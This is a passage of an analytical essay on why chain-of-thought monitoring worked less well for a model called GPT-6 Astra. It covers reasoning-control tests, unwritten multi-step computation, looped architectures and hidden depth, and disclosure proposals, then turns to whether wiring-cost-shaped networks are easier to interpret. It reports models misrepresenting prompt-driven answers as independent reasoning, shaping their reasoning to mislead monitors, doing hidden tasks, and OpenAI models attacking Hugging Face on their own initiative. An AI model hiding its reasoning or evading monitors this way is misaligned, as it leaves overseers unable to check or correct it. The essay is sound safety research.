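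Most of the gap in the reasoning-only tests came from differences in length. Astra writes less than Sol, and more often writes almost nothing, so the monitor has less to read. In three of the test settings, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning matched for length. It remained in two others, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra argued for them in its written reasoning as if it had reached them independently.

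OpenAI also tested how well the models could control their written reasoning, for instance by keeping it in lower case or avoiding certain words. A model that can do this easily could write reasoning that misleads a reader. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test and also measured the longest competition maths problems each model could solve half the time with no written reasoning.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
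|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in maths without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The result in the last row is the most striking but also the least certain. The Institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

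An independent test avoided that problem by generating new tasks at random. Each was a chain of small calculations, such as starting with a = 8 and b = 9, subtracting a from b, adding the new b to a, and so on. The models had to give the final value without writing anything down. Astra managed chains about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The tester then noticed that Astra sometimes predicted the result of a long chain without working through every step. In new versions that blocked the most obvious shortcuts, Astra still led by roughly a factor of three. A three- to fourfold increase is therefore better supported than the Institute's nearly ninefold one, though the two tests involve different skills.

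Monitoring worked much better on tasks that require a lot of writing. OpenAI gave Astra maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly during a programming job. A monitor that could see the reasoning and the actions detected the maths every time.

### Looping and the other possible causes

Looping could produce this pattern. It adds computation before each written token, so a model may need fewer tokens for the same problem. Raschka describes a 2025 paper, *Beyond Parameters*, in which reusing layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step maths. Both tests without written reasoning depend on that kind of skill.

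The size of the jump is also plausible. The exponent that Schwethelm and colleagues measured implies that a block run twice is worth about 1.4 blocks. Gould and colleagues found that models with 1.3 times as many layers could do unwritten tasks twice as long, so a second pass would let a model do unwritten tasks a little over twice as long. This estimate is very rough, because the exponent describes a model's loss, not the length of the tasks it can do. But it suggests that even two passes could account for a good part of a three- or fourfold increase.

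However, general improvement would look much the same, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80 per cent more tokens for similar results, and doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". None of them is architecture:

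- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free of training pressure.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

The best evidence for OpenAI's view is that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. A model's architecture normally stays the same throughout that training, so looping alone can't explain the increase, though it may have made the skill easier to learn.

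OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the change in control. It doesn't give evidence for this, and the statement does not cover the rise in what Astra can do without writing. OpenAI also found that the two changes were correlated, so if looping increased what Astra can do without writing, it might have contributed indirectly to the change in control. Korbak went further, attributing the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and ruling out architecture changes as a cause.

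*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the decline is too large for that. It estimates from Astra's general ability that the horizon on the Institute's maths test should have been five to nine minutes, instead of 31. Other possible causes it lists include training that accidentally put pressure on the written reasoning, and training data that now contains many accounts of laboratories monitoring their models. But the expected range is an informal reading of a trend, and the possible contamination affects the same measurement. The objection is a good reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't support looping in particular.

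OpenAI could settle much of this by training two smaller models the same way, one looped and one not, and giving both the same monitoring tests. Without such a comparison, outsiders can't tell how much looping contributed, if Astra loops at all.

### Whether OpenAI could turn up the depth later

The harshest reactions came before Pachocki's reply. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, first called the news very bad, but after the reply described the change as only a minor increase in hidden depth.

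Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood Research's paper on NLS depth, was less reassured. Greenblatt pointed out that depth could be low today and still be a "dial" that OpenAI could easily turn up. Greenblatt wanted to know whether Astra could run with many more loops after little or no extra training, and whether its design would make much greater depth a natural choice for the next model. The concern came partly from investigating a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Greenblatt and the other investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened.

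Raschka regards looping as a small change. In a first reaction, Raschka wrote that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token "just as ordinary transformer layers do", and that it does not by itself suppress the written reasoning. This is a strong argument when the looped and ordinary models have equal depth. The disagreement is mainly about adding depth after training, which requires new layers in an ordinary transformer. A developer can train a looped model with few loops, using less compute, and try more loops later.

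Published models give mixed evidence on whether a model can run more loops than it was trained with. Huginn could run with 64 loops, about twice its average in training. But an AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that another design became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. Later models, such as Ouro and Loopie, have used far fewer loops than Huginn. Each extra loop takes more compute, so a sudden move to hundreds of them is unlikely, though a gradual rise would still be feasible.

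### Cost as a motive and architecture as a cause

Astra is weak evidence that wiring costs decide architecture. Kahn presents looping as a way to cut costs, and writes that studies have found it saves 50 to 90 per cent of computing power. Comparisons at equal cost give much smaller figures. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper summarised by Raschka, reports one of the more favourable results: looped models needed about 7 to 18 per cent less training compute to reach the same loss.

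Reducing communication could still have been part of the motive. Nvidia's chief executive said that OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to Raschka. In a run that large, looping could save considerable traffic between copies of the model. But the quoted passages of The Information's report mention better performance, not savings on data movement. Kahn suggests another advantage, that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy. Even if OpenAI chose looping to reduce traffic, it would not be moving towards local designs, because a looped transformer keeps full attention.

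The evidence that a safety method has lost value is stronger. By OpenAI's own measurements, chain-of-thought monitoring is less informative for Astra than it was for Sol. The loss is partial, because monitors that also have access to the model's actions still catch a great deal, and because long reasoning still has to appear in the text. It is not known whether architecture caused the loss. If Pachocki is right that it did not, a monitoring method can weaken from one model to the next even if developers keep the transformer.

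OpenAI is looking for replacements and repairs, including monitors that read a model's activations and training that encourages legible reasoning. One commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* proposed using the loops to help with monitoring, by decoding the model's state after each loop and giving the result to the monitor as extra information. Another commenter had tried such decoding on Huginn and found that it worked. Lu and colleagues had less success with the same model, so the method would need much more testing before anyone relied on it.

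### Advice to developers and proposals for disclosure

In January 2026, about seven months before the Astra report, the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, advised developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning. It noted that other considerations could override this advice. It also suggested that a developer might give up a small gain in capability if the gain made the reasoning much less legible.

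A model with two to four loops doesn't clearly go against that advice, since it still has to write out long reasoning. If OpenAI did limit the loops to keep Astra's reasoning legible, it made roughly the kind of trade-off the Forum had in mind. OpenAI also published detailed monitorability results with the model, as the Forum had recommended. Its practice therefore partly matches the advice, but this doesn't show that the advice influenced its decisions.

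Redwood Research made a more demanding proposal on 10 September, a week after Astra's release. It asks AI companies to do three things:

- Report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, for instance as opaque serial depth, and have outsiders verify the figures. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.
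- Share evidence on how architecture and training affect monitoring, and let independent experts check it and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.
- Publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that one is safe to monitor, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

Companies could do this without handing over their designs. Redwood suggests that verifiers could interview employees, and that employees could report false statements directly to the verifiers. It also proposes measuring whether a new method improves a model's performance without written reasoning by more than the model's overall ability would predict. This would address the main uncertainty about Astra.

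OpenAI has done parts of this. Pachocki gave a rough figure for depth, but without a method or outside verification. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before release, but had too little time to finish its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI also promised in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit.

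Disclosure was incomplete elsewhere too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four measures that companies should publish, covering how natural and faithful a model's reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. In November 2026 Sheffield and colleagues were still urging developers to track and report the depth of their models. They cited Pachocki's statement as an example of the industry sometimes using the idea without naming it.

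## Are networks shaped by wiring cost easier to understand?

Networks whose connections are mostly short may be easier to understand than transformers, in which case losing some safety tools built for transformers would matter less. If each part of a network exchanges data with only a few neighbours, researchers have fewer connections to trace, and parts that work together may sit side by side. In very small networks, penalizing long connections produces visible structure. In language models, the best evidence comes from networks with few connections rather than short ones, and today's chips run such models very inefficiently.

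### Brains and their wiring budget

Wiring tightly constrains how the human brain computes. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimate that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much. Wiring also takes up a lot of space. As brains get larger, white matter, which carries the long connections, grows faster than the cortex it connects, according to *Beyond scaling*, a comparison of how different animals' brains handle this problem.

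Nervous systems seem to have evolved to keep their total wiring short, either by having fewer long connections or by placing neurons well, according to several studies cited in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013). But brains still have long connections, and the cortex uses the 3.5 watts even with those savings. *Beyond scaling* reports that in primates, a smaller fraction of neurons keeps long-range connections as the brain grows. So a purely local network was probably not the best solution, even for an organ that uses so much energy to send signals over distance. The evidence better fits a network of mostly short connections with a few long ones, which Chen and colleagues also recommend for AI hardware.

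But this is weak evidence about chips. Nerve fibres are much slower than electronic links and carry much less data, and evolution could not switch to optical fibre or stack memory on top of logic, so the best compromise for a brain may be a poor one for a data centre. *Beyond scaling* draws a closer parallel, between white matter outgrowing the cortex and attention's computation growing with the square of the text's length. But with ring attention, traffic grows no faster than arithmetic, so the parallel does not show that wires will limit transformers as they limit brains.

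Unequal starting conditions can also make a brain's wiring look more useful than it is. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) studied a network wired like a fruit fly's visual system, with 45,669 nodes and 1.5 million connections. After five training steps on a motion-detection task, its loss was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for a randomly wired network. But both networks had started from weights trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random initialisation, the gap disappeared. The fly network's lower activity also stopped being an advantage once the random network gave every node the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. The tests lasted only five or ten steps, so a difference might still appear in longer training.

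Brains are hard to interpret even though their wiring is limited. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) acknowledge this in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, where they argue that local hardware would lead to more interpretable AI. They attribute the difficulty to the complicated functions that single neurons compute, not to local wiring. But complicated neurons and local wiring may be hard to separate. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes saving communication energy in artificial networks by giving each neuron branches that do some of the computing. A network built that way could send fewer messages, but researchers would have more to explain inside each neuron.

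### Training networks to keep connections short

Experiments with artificial networks can isolate the effect of wiring cost, because researchers can train the same network with and without it. Clune and colleagues evolved small networks to look at eight pixels and decide whether both the left half and the right half contained certain patterns. In each of 25,000 generations, the better networks in a population of 1,000 produced more offspring, with random changes to their connections. In one version of the experiment, only accuracy counted. In the other, selection also favoured networks with a low connection cost:

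cost = Σ (length of connection)²

With this formula, one connection of length 4 has the same wiring cost as sixteen of length 1. The networks were tiny, with at most 129 adjustable numbers.

To measure modularity, Clune and colleagues divided each network into groups and compared the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance. The median score was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. In 56 per cent of the runs with the cost, the left and right inputs ended up in separate groups, which never happened without it. In 39 per cent of these runs, the networks also contained one node that gave the exact answer for the left half and another that gave it for the right. None of the networks without the cost had such a pair. This result bears most directly on interpretability, because a researcher could read an intermediate answer from a single node.

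The median network was 100 per cent accurate when evolved with the wiring cost and 98 per cent accurate without it. Networks evolved with the cost also adapted faster when the task changed from "both halves" to "either half", taking 3 generations instead of 65. But the cost increased modularity even on a task with no separate parts, where the network had to count dark pixels across the whole image, so a visible module doesn't always correspond to a natural part of the problem.

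Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought the idea to networks trained in the usual way. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position and adds the cost of the connections to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ · (Σ d·|w| + bias cost)

Here *w* is a connection's weight, *d* is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum across a distance of 4, but 0.5 across a distance of 1. The method also occasionally swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, if that shortens the wiring. A swap leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can remove long connections that ordinary training would keep.

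The resulting diagrams are easy to follow. When a network had to learn two unrelated formulas, it split into two separate parts, each connected only to the inputs it needed. The table gives the drop in performance.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | With the wiring penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
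| A formula built in two stages | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Linear regression from examples in the prompt | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Three tasks: separating two curved shapes, modular addition, combining permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe this as no drop or a modest one. That fits the accuracies, but two of the losses rose about eightfold and elevenfold. Both losses started out tiny, so the increase hardly matters for fitting a formula. The same relative increase might matter in a language model, because differences in loss of a few per cent decided the matched comparisons of architectures.

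The penalty also left some things unclear. The network for modular addition formed three modules, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters in a majority vote. A majority vote can often survive the loss of one voter, but removing any one module cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. So the diagram showed three modules but not how they worked together. In the regression task, which used a two-layer transformer, no single neuron held the number the model had to infer. Pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues judged modularity by eye and gave no score for it.

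Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the method also helps software that searches for circuits. The software looked for the neurons in a digit classifier that detect closed loops, for instance by comparing an 8 with a 3. Nainani reports that the software found better and sparser circuits in less time when the classifier had been trained with the wiring penalty. This test is more objective than judging a diagram by eye, but recognising digits is a very small problem. Liu and colleagues, whose experiments all ran on an ordinary processor in at most two hours, leave open whether the method would work for large language models.

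### The case for localised hardware

Seet and colleagues go further and argue that the hardware itself could make AI easier to understand. GPUs exchange large amounts of data quickly, so developers can train networks in which almost everything can interact. Slower links would force developers to use more local models, with more capable individual nodes to make up for the lost communication. Seet and colleagues expect such models to be easier to interpret.

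They have no experiments of their own and rely on an analogy with simpler models. A generalised additive model, for example, predicts an outcome by adding up a separate contribution from each input:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

If such a model predicts a house's price from its size, age and distance to a station, anyone can plot how much each of the three adds to the predicted price. Decision trees are also easy to follow, because each step tests only one input. On data in tables, boosted decision trees often beat neural networks.

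The analogy fails for language, where the meaning of a word depends on many others. An additive model can include terms for pairs of inputs, but ten inputs make 45 pairs. A vector of 4,096 numbers, a common width in language models, makes about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion groups of three. Seet and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees can't match neural networks on images and language, and that putting neural networks inside the trees makes them less interpretable. They claim only that localised architectures could remain competitive on smaller datasets, and their evidence is limited to such datasets. Their one example of a neural network trained for short connections is from Liu and colleagues, whose work they note covers only small tasks.

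The argument also uses "local" in two senses. An additive model is local because its inputs don't interact, which makes it easy to understand. A chip with short wires is local because data travels only a short distance at each step. Such a chip can still run an ordinary transformer, as Google's TPUs do, so short wires don't force a model to keep its inputs separate.

Even if the argument were sound, the hardware would be a long way off. Seet and colleagues rate six kinds of hardware, including today's digital electronics, and consider four of them expressive enough for the purpose. Three of those four are speculative, and the fourth, large-scale mechanical computing, is far too slow.

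Seet and colleagues make a more modest case for control. They expect local AI models to be easier to adjust, in the same way that doctors can change a person's behaviour by stimulating a particular part of the brain without fully understanding it. But their main example of control without understanding is activation steering, which already works on transformers and some recurrent models. A local architecture might make such control more precise, but the control doesn't require one.

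### Few connections in a language model

The best evidence from language models comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This method limits the number of connections but not their length, so a neuron can still connect to any position in the residual stream.

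Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do a given task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. When sparse and ordinary models had the same overall ability, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

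Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did make this mistake. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made it too, so lessons from a readable model may apply to models that are harder to read.

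In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, found the words where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to recover at least three-quarters of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than a quarter.

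On the strictest measure, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model passed, as did 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. The sparse models did clearly better, but about 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model still had no reliable short description. Even a rule that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

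Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as ordinary models of the same ability. A GPU's matrix units work on solid blocks of numbers, and when a model's nonzero weights are scattered, most of each block is zeros. An H100's other arithmetic units could skip the zeros, but they are about 16 times slower than the matrix units.

Custom chips would not remove the problem. To use scattered weights efficiently, a chip needs connections that can carry any weight from memory to the right arithmetic unit, and these take up room that could hold more arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered weights can never match ordinary ones in efficiency. Here, wiring costs favour the networks that are harder to interpret. An ordinary matrix multiplication has far more connections to explain, but its regular pattern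 lets a systolic array compute it using short links between neighbouring units.

That reasoning depends on the weights coming from memory. A chip with its weights fixed in metal, like the one designed for gpt-oss, might suit sparse models better, because a weight of zero would need no wire. But such a chip would still be an expensive way to run a model that starts out so far behind. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. They propose using sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 for research, and linking sparse models to ordinary ones to help explain particular behaviours such as deception.

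It is also unclear whether the number or the length of connections matters more for interpretability. In Clune and colleagues' experiments, a cost based only on the number of connections increased modularity about as much as one based on length. But Liu and colleagues found that a penalty that ignored distance made networks sparse but not modular. If number matters more, an architecture chosen for its short wires could have just as many connections and be no easier to understand.

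Models can also become easier to understand without any limit on wiring. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) built networks at Meta in which trained routers choose each token's next module, so tokens can pass through the modules in any order. The models performed about as well as ordinary ones on images and a set of web text. Many of the paths were easy to interpret. For instance, some tokens that followed the same path were forms of the verb "to be". But if the modules sat on different chips, this routing would create the same long-distance traffic as a mixture of experts.

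### When simple steps are hard to summarise

A network can be easy to follow at every step and still be hard to understand as a whole. A cellular model with a million cells, each updated a thousand times, performs a billion small operations. A researcher might know the rule for each operation and still have no short explanation of why the model gave a particular answer. Similarly, someone who knows all eight entries of Rule 110 would ordinarily have to run it to find out what the row looks like after a thousand steps.

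The sparse transformers already show this problem on a small scale. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model. Those of the bracket circuit, which does an only slightly harder task, have 283, and components left out of the circuit's description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if all goes well. They also think such models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

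Restricting where information can flow does not solve this. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) describes a language model whose late layers let tokens attend only within small blocks of text, with a reported 4 per cent drop in performance. The paper argues that this restriction lets analysts prove that certain flows of information are impossible. Such a proof could be useful because it holds for every input, including rare ones that no test covers. But it doesn't explain what the model does with the information it has, and the late layers can still use anything that earlier layers brought in from outside the block.

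A hierarchy would help more, because researchers could describe a group of parts by what it does and ignore the steps inside. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs can make networks hierarchical. In their simulations, networks without such a cost did not become hierarchical, even on hierarchical tasks. Networks with the cost developed a hierarchy of modules, performed better and adapted faster to new tasks. If large language models trained to save wiring also became hierarchical, their many local steps would be much easier to summarise.
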